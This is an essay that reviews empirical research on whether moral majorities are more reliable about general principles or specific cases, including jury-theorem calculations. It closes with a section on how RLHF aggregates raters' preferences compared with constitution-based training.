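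Prothro and Grigg's survey included a general claim that divided people. Some theorists had argued that democracy depends on belief in absolute values, and others that it depends on rejecting the idea that there is only one truth. Voters in both regions were closer to an even split than to agreement about whether there is only one truth. Prothro and Grigg left the item out of their main results because it had no direct bearing on how people gain political power. Their reason was sensible, and the item isn't clearly a moral one. Still, they found near-unanimity on the five abstract statements they reported, not on every abstract statement they asked about.

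To avoid the problem, researchers would need to sample principles and cases by rules that don't depend on how much people disagree about them. For cases, they could contact people at random times and ask them to describe the last thing they did that affected someone else, whether or not it seemed to raise a moral question. Other people would then judge these actions. Most would probably be ordinary actions that nobody would object to, such as paying for coffee, answering a colleague's question or collecting a child from school.

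A random sample of principles is harder to define than a random sample of cases, because nobody has a list of all principles. Researchers could ask people which principles they would cite for each act in the sample of cases, then ask a separate group whether they accept those principles. Both sets of questions would then at least relate to the same acts. The results would also show whether people disagree about acts that a widely accepted principle covers, or mostly about acts that fall under several competing principles.

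### Everyday moral conflicts

Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues (2014) used part of this method in *Morality in everyday life*. They messaged 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada at random times over three days, asking whether they had recently done, experienced, seen or heard about anything moral or immoral. Participants reported such an event in just under 30% of their answers. Because the timing was random, these events are much more typical of daily life than trolley problems are. But participants had to notice that an event was moral or immoral, so they would not have reported ordinary acts that raised no moral question for them. The study also can't measure agreement, because the researchers didn't ask large groups of other people to judge the same events.

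Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025), in *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*, analyzed 369,161 posts and about 11 million comments from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The most common conflicts were about what people owe to friends, relatives and others because of their relationship. Posts about honesty drew the most condemnation. This gives some reason to doubt that agreement about lying disappears when people hear the details, although people could widely condemn dishonesty and still disagree about individual lies.

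These conflicts are far more varied than the dilemmas that psychologists write, but they are not a random sample, because people choose what to post. They are more likely to post after a quarrel, when someone else already thinks they were wrong, so the forum probably contains a much larger share of disputed cases than everyday life does. Readers are also mostly judging one person's account of the quarrel, and some will have read earlier comments before giving their own verdict.

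A collection of disputes will exaggerate how often people disagree about their everyday dealings. But people mostly seek advice about disputed cases, so for someone deciding whether to ask the public about a family dispute, such a collection may still be a better sample than a large set of uncontroversial cases, such as returning a borrowed umbrella.

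## Which judgment is mistaken when the general and the specific conflict

On some moral questions, most people give one answer in general terms and the opposite answer about a particular example, a pattern the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong named the abstract/concrete paradox. If the two answers really contradict each other, the majority is wrong at one of the two levels. These conflicts provide more direct evidence than surveys of agreement, which can't show whether a majority is wrong about a general question or a specific one.

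### Responsibility in a determined world

The best-known example comes from Nichols and Knobe's *Moral Responsibility and Determinism* (2007), which surveyed undergraduates at the University of Utah. The students read about two imaginary universes. In Universe A, earlier events completely cause everything that happens, so John's decision to have French fries for lunch had to happen. Universe B is similar, except that earlier events don't make human decisions inevitable. Over 90% of the students thought our own universe was more like B.

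Some students then answered the general question of whether a person in Universe A can be fully morally responsible for their actions, and 86% of them said no. Others read about Bill, who lives in Universe A and wants to be with his secretary. He sets up a device that burns down his house while he is away, killing his wife and three children. Of those who read this story, 72% said that Bill is fully morally responsible.

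If nobody in Universe A can be responsible, then Bill can't be. Each student answered only one question, but Nichols and Knobe assigned the questions at random, so the two groups probably held similar views. If they did, at least 58% of the students (86% + 72% − 100%) would have given both answers when asked each question separately.

If people in Universe A can be responsible and Bill is, then 86% of the students were wrong about the general question and 28% about Bill, an average of 57%. If nobody in Universe A can be responsible, then 14% were wrong about the general question and 72% about Bill, an average of 43%. Many answers were wrong either way, but we can't tell from the percentages whether most of the errors were about the general question or about Bill.

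Nichols and Knobe worried that students might have lost track of the determined universe while reading the longer story, so they tried a single sentence in which Bill stabs his family to death. 50% said he could be fully responsible, still a significantly higher share than for the general question, though the comparison involved only 41 students.

In a further experiment, they compared a rapist with a man called Mark who cheats on his taxes. Mandelbaum and Ripley (2012), in *Explaining the Abstract/Concrete Paradoxes in Moral Psychology*, give the percentages for those two cases, which can be set beside the earlier ones:

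| Who is in Universe A | Share who accepted full responsibility |
|---|---|
| People in general | 14% |
| Mark, who cheats on his taxes | 23% |
| Bill, who stabs his family | 50% |
| Bill, who rapes a stranger | 64% |
| Bill, who burns down his house with his family inside | 72% |

The questions differed slightly, since students judged whether the last man *was* fully responsible and whether the others *could* be. Still, Mark's case is about as specific as the rapist's, and the answers about him were much closer to the answers about people in general. If specificity were the main cause of the paradox, the two cases should have had similar results. Most students also said that Mark could be fully responsible if he lived in Universe B, so they weren't simply lenient about tax fraud.

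Other researchers have found similar results. Nadelhoffer et al. (2020) describe how people generally tend to hold specific individuals responsible in deterministic worlds but deny responsibility when considering the question in the abstract. Nadelhoffer et al. add that researchers still disagree about which view of responsibility the findings support.

### Genetic luck and legal decisions

Freiman and Nichols, in *Is Desert in the Details?*, looked for the same pattern in judgments about what people deserve. Many political philosophers think that nobody deserves to be richer because of luck in the traits they were born with. Freiman and Nichols asked some participants to suppose that some people make more money than others solely because of genetic advantages. The participants' agreement that these people deserve the extra money averaged 2.78 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral.

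Other participants read about two jazz singers, Amy and Beth, who practice equally hard. Beth has a better voice because of her genes, so she attracts bigger audiences and earns more. Agreement that she deserves the extra money averaged 4.57. In a similar story about two jugglers, the average was 4.86. Answers about whether the extra money was fair followed the same pattern.

These effects are large, but each comparison included only 32 people. The average for the singers is also not far above neutral, so many participants may have been undecided or disagreed.

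The stories also contain facts that the general question leaves out. Someone who hears about people getting rich solely through their genes may imagine people who did nothing for the money, whereas Beth practices. But Amy practices just as hard, so practice can't explain why Beth would deserve more than Amy. Beth's audiences are a better explanation, because a participant might think that performers deserve whatever their audiences choose to pay.

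Legal training doesn't seem to prevent such inconsistencies. Struchiner and colleagues (2020), in *Legal decision-making and the abstract/concrete paradox*, gave lay people and professional judges legal questions in abstract or concrete form. Some questions involved a broad principle such as human dignity, and others a narrow rule. Both groups sometimes reached opposite conclusions on the abstract and concrete forms of a question, and the effect was largest among highly empathic people.

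Researchers later repeated the experiment in Poland with 72 judges, 183 law students and 86 other students. In one scenario, the state pays for drugs on an official list, and for other drugs only if the health minister agrees. Participants decided whether a court should overturn the minister's refusal to pay for a drug a patient needs. They read a general question, a description of one unnamed woman, or the same description with her name, age, home and illness.

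Across four scenarios, the researchers estimated that 36% favored overturning the official decision in the general version, 44% in the version about an unnamed person, and 48% in the version with names and other legally irrelevant details. Much of the shift therefore came from describing one person's situation. Judges' opinions shifted about as much as everyone else's. On average, though, most people opposed overturning the decision in all three versions.

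### Emotion and broken norms

Nichols and Knobe think the most plausible explanation of their results is that emotion distorts people's answers about the concrete case. On this view, people believe that nobody can be responsible in a determined world, but their horror at what Bill did stops them from applying that belief to him. An experiment by the psychologist Jennifer Lerner and colleagues shows that emotion can distort judgments of responsibility. People who had watched a film of a bully beating up a teenager assigned more responsibility for unrelated acts of negligence than people who had watched abstract figures.

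But emotion may also help people judge well. Nichols and Knobe compare judging responsibility to deciding whether your best friend's poem is moving. Your feelings about the poem are part of how you judge it, while your feelings about your friend get in the way. Horror at a murder could likewise help or interfere. If people need that horror to recognize responsibility, their calm answers to the general question may be the mistaken ones.

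Evidence also suggests that the paradox doesn't require strong emotion. Mandelbaum and Ripley cite a study in which Florian Cova and colleagues put Nichols and Knobe's questions to patients with a form of dementia that blunts emotion. If people blamed Bill out of horror, these patients should have blamed him less often than healthy people did, but the two groups gave similar answers.

Mandelbaum and Ripley therefore propose that people unconsciously believe that whenever someone or something breaks a norm, some agent is responsible. On their account, a student who reads about Bill reasons roughly as follows, without being aware of all the steps:

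1. Bill's decision was inevitable, so he is not responsible.
2. Something terrible has happened, so someone must be responsible.
3. These beliefs conflict, which is uncomfortable.
4. The belief that someone must be responsible is more firmly held, so Bill is responsible after all.

The general question mentions no broken norm, so students who answer it can stop at the first step. Mandelbaum and Ripley think the same belief explains why people accuse a car of hating them when it won't start, but don't credit it with good intentions when it starts.

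They do not think the belief is true. A storm can blow a tree onto a child without anyone being responsible. So if their explanation is right, people blame Bill because of a false generalization, and the error in their judgment of the case comes from a general belief. That would be a good reason not to rely on the verdict, though it wouldn't prove that Bill is innocent.

The tax example is a problem for Mandelbaum and Ripley's hypothesis. Mark also broke a norm, yet only 23% of students said he could be fully responsible. Mandelbaum and Ripley reply that rape is worse and more upsetting than tax fraud, so it creates a stronger conflict between beliefs. That could explain why students blamed the rapist more, but it doesn't explain why most of them could hold no one responsible for Mark's offense.

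### Missing facts and merely apparent conflicts

Other explanations cast doubt on the general answer. Freiman and Nichols mention Adam Smith's view that people perceive virtue and vice clearly only in particular examples. They add that people constantly judge who deserves what in particular cases but rarely discuss principles of desert, so practice may make people better at judging particular cases.

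Freiman and Nichols also compare morality with grammar. Many English speakers would probably accept a rule that a name must come before any pronoun linked to it. But they would also accept the sentence "Before he went to the dance, John greased his hair", which breaks the rule. Linguists trust the judgment about the sentence and reject the rule.

The comparison with language is less helpful than it looks, because what counts as good English depends largely on what competent speakers accept, so they can't all be wrong about an ordinary sentence. The members of a society could all be wrong about an ordinary moral case, unless their morality is correct by definition. Freiman and Nichols also give an argument for trusting the general judgment, which is that a general question isolates the morally important feature, while a story may distract people from it. They don't decide between the two kinds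 of judgment.

Missing facts don't explain every difference between abstract and concrete answers either. In a game that Deborah Small and George Loewenstein designed, players could keep a sum of money or give it up to benefit the rest of their group. Players who gave up their money could then pay to punish a randomly selected player who had kept theirs. Some set the punishment before drawing that player's number, and others set it afterwards. Nobody learned whose number it was, yet the players who had already drawn a number chose harsher punishments.

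The draw gave the players no new information about what the other person had done. If only one level of punishment was appropriate, at least one group was wrong on average. But the players could have been too harsh after the draw or too lenient before it.

Reuter (2012) argues in *The Abstract/Concrete Paradox in Moral Psychology* that researchers have mixed up several phenomena and that people's answers only appear to conflict. If so, these experiments aren't evidence that mistaken intuitions are common. Reuter's view seems plausible for the question about genetic luck, because participants who read only the general version may have been thinking of people unlike Beth. It is harder to reconcile the answers that nobody in Universe A can be fully responsible and that Bill, who lives there, is. Students might have used "responsible" in two senses, or some might not have believed that Bill's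 decision was inevitable.

Nichols and Knobe asked 19 people which answer they would keep. Ten kept the general claim and nine kept the verdict on Bill. But the instructions said the two claims were inconsistent and gave no option to disagree, so we can't tell from this result whether participants saw a conflict themselves. Struchiner and colleagues also had people judge both forms of a legal question, either together or one after the other, and found no single pattern in how people resolved the difference. Neither experiment supports the idea that people, on reflection, consistently prefer either principles or case judgments.

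### What would locate the error

The explanations make different predictions, so researchers could test them against each other:

| Explanation | Answer it casts doubt on | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion distorts judgment | The concrete one | People who feel little emotion give the general answer about Bill too |
| The general question leaves out relevant facts | The general one | Adding those facts in general terms removes the difference |
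| People assume that someone is responsible for every broken norm | The concrete one | People also blame someone in Universe A for a strange but harmless act |
| The answers don't conflict | Neither | People who give both answers can explain how both are true |

For example, wearing a clown suit to a business meeting breaks a norm, in Mandelbaum and Ripley's broad sense, but doesn't horrify people. If students said that a man in Universe A was fully responsible for doing this, the result would favor Mandelbaum and Ripley's hypothesis over the one about emotion. To test for missing facts, researchers could ask whether people deserve extra money when they practice hard, have a genetic advantage and attract bigger audiences. If the answers then matched those about Beth, the original general question had probably led people to think of the wrong examples.

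Even if one of these explanations is right, it might not settle which answer is true. Nichols and Knobe note that a distorted process can still produce a correct conclusion. Similarly, Huemer says that finding a bias in an intuition is no reason to believe the opposite. A contradiction shows that at least one answer is wrong, but researchers need evidence that doesn't depend on either answer to find out which.

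Such evidence is sometimes available. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Moral Philosophy* describes experiments by Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery on moral luck. People judge a drunk driver who causes an accident to be more negligent than one who gets home safely. Kneer and Machery found that people do this because knowing about an accident makes them overestimate how likely it was. If the two drivers took the same risk, people are making a factual mistake about the unlucky one, which is a reason to distrust the harsher verdict in particular. Nobody has a comparable way to check whether Bill is responsible.

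### How often framing changes a judgment

Framing effects show that people can also contradict themselves without moving between general and specific questions. Sinnott-Armstrong used these effects to argue that moral intuitions are unreliable and that nobody is justified in holding one without further support.

Demaree-Cotton replies that he would have to show how often framing changes people's answers, not just that it sometimes does. She collected results from framing experiments, including the one about the car seller's lie, and estimated how likely a participant in each was to have answered differently if given the other version. Across thirty statistically significant effects, the average chance was about 20%, so about 80% of judgments would have stayed the same.

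The effects varied widely. In one experiment, participants read several trolley dilemmas, with the sacrifice people find most acceptable either first or last. The share who said one shouldn't divert the trolley to a side track was 32% in one order and 68% in the other. But the share who said one shouldn't push a man off a footbridge was almost the same in both orders, at 76% and 80%.

Demaree-Cotton left out comparisons without a significant effect. Including the twelve she lists would reduce the average change from 20% to about 16%. She adds that framing probably has less influence on everyday moral views, because the experiments mostly involve strange dilemmas on which people have weak opinions. Outside morality, framing has less effect on strongly held attitudes.

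Sinnott-Armstrong suggests that a belief isn't justified if its holder should assign it a 45% chance of being wrong. Demaree-Cotton compares this with her estimate of 20% and concludes that he hasn't shown that moral intuitions in general are unreliable. She thinks an 80% chance of being right is probably enough to give a belief some initial justification, although she admits that her intuition about where to draw the line is weak.

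### How much error framing reveals

Demaree-Cotton estimates the chance that a person's answer would change, which is different from the chance that it is wrong. Suppose a question has one right answer and 20% of people change theirs when the framing changes. Each of them is wrong in one version and right in the other, so they add 10 percentage points to the average error rate. The other 80% could all be right or all be wrong, so the average error rate is between 10% and 90%.

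So the comparison with 45% is, if anything, too generous to Sinnott-Armstrong, because framing alone guarantees much less error than that. But the estimate also doesn't show that people are right 80% of the time. Demaree-Cotton claims only that framing effects don't defeat any justification moral intuitions may have, and her argument supports that claim.

A defender of Sinnott-Armstrong could reply that her figures are net differences, which may underestimate how many people change their minds. If 30% of people switched from yes to no and 10% switched from no to yes, the totals would differ by only 20 points although 40% had switched. Framing alone would then guarantee an average error rate of 20%, which is twice the rate implied by the net difference but still well below 45%.

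A more serious worry is that people outside a laboratory may encounter many frames at once. If a judgment had an independent 20% chance of depending on each of five frames, it would depend on at least one about 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). Demaree-Cotton acknowledges this but replies that nobody has studied how such frames interact. They could partly cancel out, or the same people could be susceptible to all of them. Until someone does study this, her estimate is weak evidence about ordinary life, though it is good evidence about the effect of one frame at a time.

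For majority judgments, it also matters whether the change crosses 50%. A clear majority thought the car seller's lie was worse when he told it to a friend, whichever order the versions came in. But in nine of Demaree-Cotton's thirty effects, the share who accepted the claim did cross 50%, so a researcher could have reported the opposite majority by choosing a different version of the questionnaire. Three of the nine came from an experiment with only 25 people in each order. Another came from replacing a character called Jim with "you", which Demaree-Cotton thinks may be a morally relevant change.

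Her figures also include answers about general principles. These come from an experiment in which Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman varied the order of moral scenarios and then asked participants about the principles behind them. One principle was that killing one person as a means of saving several others is worse than killing one as a side effect of saving them. The order of the scenarios affected whether philosophers accepted this principle, with 62% accepting it after one order and 46% after the other.

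In this experiment, order had a significant effect in 11 of 12 comparisons involving cases, but in only 4 of 12 involving principles. Schwitzgebel and Cushman varied the order of the cases, so any effect on the principles had to be indirect. The difference therefore doesn't show that judgments about principles are more reliable. To compare the two kinds of judgment fairly, researchers would also have to vary the order of the principles and see how much the answers about them changed.

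## Whether pooling many judgments removes the errors

A majority can be right much more often than its members, because their mistakes may cancel out. So even if individuals judge specific cases less reliably than general principles, majorities may not. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published a theorem about when a majority is more reliable than its members.

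### Condorcet's jury theorem

The theorem concerns a group that votes between two answers, one of which is correct. It makes two assumptions:

- Every voter has the same probability of being right, p, and p is above one half.
- Whether one voter is right is independent of whether the others are.

It follows that a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and that its chance of being right rises towards 100% as the group grows. (The group has an odd number of members, so there are no ties.)

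For example, if three voters are each right 60% of the time, all three are right 21.6% of the time (0.6³) and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time (3 × 0.6² × 0.4). The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. For any odd number of voters n, the chance that the majority is right is the sum of

C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. For larger groups, and for some values of p that break the first assumption, this gives:

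| How often each person is right | Majority of 101 is right | Majority of 1,001 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 55% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 51% | 58% | 74% |
| 45% | 16% | under 0.1% |

Suppose people are right about principles 90% of the time and about cases only 60% of the time. A majority of 101 people is then practically certain to be right about a principle and 98% likely to be right about a case, so a 30-point gap in individual accuracy shrinks to 2 points for majorities. But if individual accuracy about cases falls to 45%, the majority is usually wrong, and adding more people makes it more likely to be wrong. Individuals could therefore be less reliable about cases than about principles while majorities are almost equally reliable about both, unless people are more often wrong than right about some of the cases.

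The Condorcet jury theorem assumes, without support, that people are right more than half the time. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) argues that the theorem's conclusion will almost surely fail for an arbitrary sequence of independent voters, unless the votes of better judges count for more. That result depends on what counts as arbitrary, but it is a good reason not to assume that voters are competent.

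Voters don't have to be equally accurate, however. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) reviews later work that found the majority's accuracy still approaches 100% as the group grows, if voters are independent and their average accuracy stays above one half. In small groups, the result also depends on how accuracy is distributed among the voters. *More, better or different?* (2024) compares two three-person juries, each with an average accuracy of 70%. If each juror is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time. If two jurors are always right and the third is right only 10% of the time, the majority is always right.

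### Judgments that are not independent

The assumption of independence is harder to defend. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann point out that votes can be correlated even when voters don't influence each other, because people share evidence, concepts and circumstances. If a lying witness fools one juror, the witness has probably fooled others. Similarly, people with similar upbringings who judge the angry owner's case from the same description may make the same errors.

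One can estimate how much this matters by scoring each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The correlation r between two people's scores is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. The share of people who are right is the average of n such scores. Its variance, which measures how much that share varies from question to question, is

p(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

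where r is the average correlation. For independent judgments r is 0, and the variance is p(1 − p)/n. So n correlated judgments produce an average that varies as much as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. If r is 0.1, 101 people count as 101/11, or about nine. Adding more people hardly helps, because the result can never exceed 1/r, which here is ten. A majority of nine independent people who are each right 60% of the time is right 73% of the time, compared with 98% for 101.

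This formula concerns only the variance of an average, and doesn't determine how often the majority is right. Braha and de Aguiar credit Kaniovski with the finding that groups with the same individual accuracy and the same correlation can have very different majorities. Two imaginary groups of 101 people illustrate this. In both, each person is right 60% of the time and the correlation is 0.1:

| How the judgments depend on each other | Majority is right |
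|---|---|
| On one question in ten, everyone copies the same source, which is right 60% of the time. On the rest, they judge independently. | 94% |
| On every question, each person has a 32% chance of copying one leader, who is right 60% of the time, and otherwise judges independently. | 61% |

The group with a leader does much worse because the leader affects every question. When the leader is wrong, each person has only a 41% chance of being right, so the majority is nearly always wrong too. In a much larger group, the majority would be right 60% of the time, as often as the leader. Boland and colleagues proved in 1989 that a single influential source can limit a group's accuracy in this way, however large the group is. In *Bridging Dependence*, Karge (2026) restates this kind of model in terms of correlation.

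Dependence between voters doesn't always do so much damage. In 1992 Ladha found conditions under which a majority of correlated voters still does better than the average voter. According to Braha and de Aguiar, Pivato later showed that large majorities can be reliable if the average correlation between voters becomes small as the group grows, as can happen when people mostly influence those near them.

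In Braha and de Aguiar's model of discussion before a vote, uninformed voters repeatedly copy or oppose the people they meet, while a few committed leaders never change their minds. When everyone can meet everyone else and voters end up right more than half the time, the majority is more likely to be right than a randomly chosen voter. But discussion can make the majority less accurate than if voters had listened only to the leaders. In simulations, this loss of accuracy was greater in networks with a few very well-connected people. The voters in this model don't exchange reasons, so moral discussion may work better than the model predicts, because someone can notice a consideration that everyone else had missed.

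### How often people change their own answers

Asking people the same moral question twice gives some idea of how noisy their individual judgments are. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) reports the published results from the six dilemmas in Rehren's thesis. Participants answered on a seven-point scale, and 288 of them answered again about a week later. A reversal was a change from one side of the midpoint to the other.

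On average, 14% of participants reversed their judgment of a given dilemma. The highest rate, 20%, was for a dilemma about diverting poisonous gas from a room with five workers to a room with one. The lowest, 8%, was for a dilemma about a surgeon who could kill a healthy patient and use his organs to save five others. The descriptions were closely matched in length and structure, so specificity can't explain the difference. The reversals were also spread across many people. Just over half of the participants reversed at least one judgment, and most of them did so on only one or two dilemmas.

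The published figures support Rehren's conclusion that reasons don't easily explain these changes. Participants who had reversed a judgment between the first two sessions had about five times the odds of reversing it again by the third. Participants who said they had changed their minds after thinking or talking about the dilemmas accounted for only about 19% of the reversals.

Rehren's reversal rates for general moral statements are similar to those for the dilemmas but cover much longer intervals. Depending on the moral topic, 13–20% of people reversed their judgment of a statement over two and a half years, and 10–15% did so over the following year. If opinions drift over the years, people might have reversed their judgments of general statements less often than their judgments of dilemmas over a single week.

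Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, repeated questions more often. They asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the order of the patients and their features shuffled so that people would be less likely to recognize the pairs. The analysis covered 19 people in one study and 52 in another. They measured stability for each repeated pair as the share of a person's answers that favored the patient they chose more often, so it can't fall below 50%.

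In the larger study, the patients differed in the years of life they would gain, their elderly dependents, their time on the waiting list, the hours they could work and their weight. The results for the six repeated pairs were:

| Pair | Features on which the patients differed | Choices for the more popular patient | Average stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy 1 | 5 | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Easy 2 | 4 | 99.7% | 99.6% |
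| Easy 3 | 3 | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| Hard 1 | 5 | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Hard 2 | 5 | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Hard 3 | 5 | 71.9% | 87.9% |

The first easy pair differed on as many features as the hard ones, but people judged it far more consistently. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave each feature and used the weights to calculate a priority score for every patient. On the hard pairs, people were less stable when the two patients' scores were close. This is evidence that people waver when the choice is close and that the amount of detail matters little, although only six pairs were repeated.

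Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual answer to a repeated pair 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair. Answers were most stable when one feature favored one patient and seven favored the other. They were less stable when two features favored each patient and the other four were equal. The less stable pairs therefore had fewer differences, but those differences were evenly balanced. This is good evidence that conflict makes judgments unstable independently of how many details differ.

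### What noise does to a majority

Noise of this size usually does little harm to a majority. Suppose everyone has a settled view about the poisonous gas but gives the opposite answer 7.6% of the time, independently on each occasion. Two answers from the same person then differ 14% of the time (2 × 0.076 × 0.924), which is the average rate that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found. If 60% of people have the settled view that one should divert the gas, about 58.5% will say so on a given day:

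0.6 × 0.924 + 0.4 × 0.076 = 0.585

If people on both sides give the opposite of their usual answer equally often, the majority shrinks slightly but, with enough people, stays on the same side. If one side does so more often, the changes favor the other side and could reverse the majority. For example, if 55% usually favor diverting the gas but give the opposite answer 15% of the time, while the other 45% never change theirs, only about 47% will say that one should divert it.

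In the second hard pair, patient A would gain 10 years of life and had waited five years, while patient B would gain 20 and had waited three. A received 52.9% of the choices, but Boerstler and colleagues say that instability makes it difficult to be certain that A is the dominant choice.

The uncertainty is justified, but the small number of participants is a bigger problem than the instability. Each person could judge the pair up to 20 times, but the reported averages and spreads imply a correlation of about 0.6 between one person's answers. By the formula for correlated judgments, 20 such answers are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones, and the answers from all 52 people are equivalent to about 80. A share based on 80 independent answers has a standard error (its typical sampling error) of about 5.5 points, and A's share was only 2.9 points above one half. Adding more people would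 reduce this error much more than asking the same people for another two weeks.

### Noise or a change of view

Some instability may come from people improving their views. To test this, Keswani and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session and checked how often a person's models from two sessions predicted the same choice. Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions increased. Independent noise alone would make answers two days apart differ as much as answers ten days apart, so the decline is some evidence of a real change, though the correlation was only −0.12.

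Keswani and colleagues also found that people with stable answers came to rely on fewer features over the sessions. They note that these people may have worked out what mattered to them, or may have been tired and stopped reading carefully. Another group gave unstable answers and kept changing how much weight they gave each feature. These people may have considered each pair afresh or answered partly at random. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't distinguish these explanations, and that researchers also need to know people's reasons.

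Instability was more common when participants found a pair difficult, used many features or took longer to answer. Keswani and colleagues infer that the instability isn't just random noise. But noise alone would also make choices less stable on difficult pairs, because a passing mood can change the choice when two patients seem almost equally deserving.

When pooling judgments, it matters more whether people change in the same direction. If half the participants come to care more about waiting time and half come to care less, the pooled verdict may not change, even if every participant had good reasons. If fatigue makes everyone ignore waiting time, the pooled verdict will change for a bad reason. Boerstler and colleagues say they didn't assess how stable the pooled verdicts were. Researchers could do so by checking whether the majority chose the same patient in every session.

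### Errors that most people share

Pooling judgments can't remove an error that most people share. Suppose people judge a large set of cases correctly 60% of the time on average. On three quarters of the cases, each person has a 70% chance of being right. On the other quarter, a common prejudice misleads people, and each has only a 30% chance. People's errors on any one case are independent. A majority of 101 people will be right about almost all of the ordinary cases and wrong about almost all of the others, so it will be right about 75% of the time. A majority of a million people would do no better. If each person instead had a 60% chance of being right on every case, the majority of 101 would be right about 98% of the time, as the Condorcet jury theorem predicts.

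When all the cases are taken together, ignoring which ones involved the prejudice, the correlation between two people's scores is 0.125. Shared bias is therefore one source of the correlation that weakens the jury theorem. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a general form of this dilemma. If we group questions by everything that affects people's judgments, errors within a group may be independent, but people will be wrong more often than right in some groups. Grouping questions by fewer of these factors may leave people right more than half the time in each group, but their errors will be correlated.

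They add that people are probably right more often than wrong across all judgment tasks, but mostly wrong on some very specific types, such as trials in which a lying witness seems honest. This resembles the gradient claim, but "specific" here describes a narrow class of questions. Sorting questions into narrower classes doesn't lower average accuracy, because some classes will be above the average and others below it. But a majority could judge most cases well and still be reliably wrong about cases that involve, say, an unpopular group.

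The majorities who told Prothro and Grigg that they would keep an elected Communist mayor out of office may have been wrong because of a shared dislike of Communists. If so, interviewing more voters would only have made a mistaken majority more likely. Pooling can fail in the same way for general principles. If most voters had shared Alexander Stephens's belief in a natural hierarchy of races, pooling their views would not have corrected it.

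Noise and shared bias would look very different in the data:

| What researchers do | If the errors are noise | If the errors are a shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the same person again | The answer sometimes changes | The answer stays the same |
| Compare different people | They disagree more | They agree on the wrong answer |
| Ask many more people | The majority becomes more accurate | The majority becomes more certain to be wrong |

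The repeated-question studies mostly measure noise, with some real changes of view mixed in. They are good evidence that individuals are unreliable about close cases, but weak evidence that majorities are, because pooling removes much of this instability. They also can't detect a shared bias. In the third easy kidney pair, 99.5% of choices went to a patient who had waited longer, could work more hours and was of normal weight, over one who was morbidly obese. A participant who chose the first patient out of prejudice against obese people would have given the same answer in every session and agreed with nearly everyone else.

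Surveys of agreement have the same limitation. Framing effects are an intermediate case. Wording that everyone reads can push them all in one direction, but some of the effect will cancel out if researchers vary the wording from person to person.

To find a shared bias, researchers would have to vary the feature they suspect. They could show two groups the same two patients, changing only which patient is obese, and see whether the majority's choice of who gets the kidney changes. If it did, they would still have to show that weight was irrelevant, because obesity might affect how well a transplant works. To test whether case judgments are less reliable than principles, they would then have to look for the same bias in people's principles, for example by asking whether heavier patients should have lower priority in general. If most people rejected that principle but most people in each group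 gave the kidney to the thinner patient, a shared bias would be affecting their case judgments more than their principles.

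## Whether AI systems should learn from case ratings, principles or both

AI developers who train models on human judgments have to pool those judgments too, and their methods don't always follow the majority. They can collect ratings of specific answers (as in RLHF), write general principles into a constitution, or use each kind of judgment to correct the other. If majority judgments were less reliable about specific cases than about general principles, that would count against RLHF and in favor of constitutions.

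The main argument for learning from cases is still that people are better at recognizing good answers than at defining them. Halpern and colleagues explain that this is because people's judgments depend on tacit knowledge and subtle tradeoffs. For example, a rater who compares two replies to a grieving user may prefer the one with the better tone but be unable to write a rule that produces that tone.

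### How RLHF turns ratings into one score

To fit a reward model's scores to the raters' choices, most developers assume the Bradley–Terry model of how the two are related. If two responses to the same prompt have scores r₁ and r₂, the chance that a rater prefers the first is

1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Equal scores give each option a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scored option a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

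When raters have different values, there may be no scores that reproduce all their choices, so training has to compromise. Halpern and colleagues show that in an ideal case, with unlimited comparisons and a separate score for each response, the scores rank responses in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule. A response's Borda score is the chance that a random rater prefers it to another response drawn at random.

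Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot whether to tell a dying man that his son is on the way, when the son is not coming. Answer A recommends the comforting lie, B recommends telling the truth, and C recommends talking about the son without saying whether he will come. Of 100 raters, 60 rank A first, C second and B last. The other 40 rank C first, B second and A last.

| Answer | Raters who prefer it to A | To B | To C | Borda score | Reward score |
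|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: tell the lie | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| B: tell the truth | 40% | – | 0% | 20% | −1.24 |
| C: avoid the subject | 40% | 100% | – | 70% | 0.31 |

C gets the highest score, although most raters prefer A to C. The fitted scores imply that 58% of raters prefer C to A, but only 40% do.

Further training increases the difference. In the ideal case, it multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(βr), where r is the reward score and β measures how hard the developer pushes the model towards high scores. If the model originally gave all three answers equally often and β is 10, it will give answer C about 95% of the time.

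C may be a good answer, since no rater ranks it last. According to Halpern and colleagues, the Borda count favors broadly acceptable responses over polarizing ones, and its critics complain that this rewards bland responses. But the Condorcet jury theorem is about majorities, so it doesn't directly support RLHF. If A is the right answer, then 60% of the raters are right, but RLHF still trains the model to give C.

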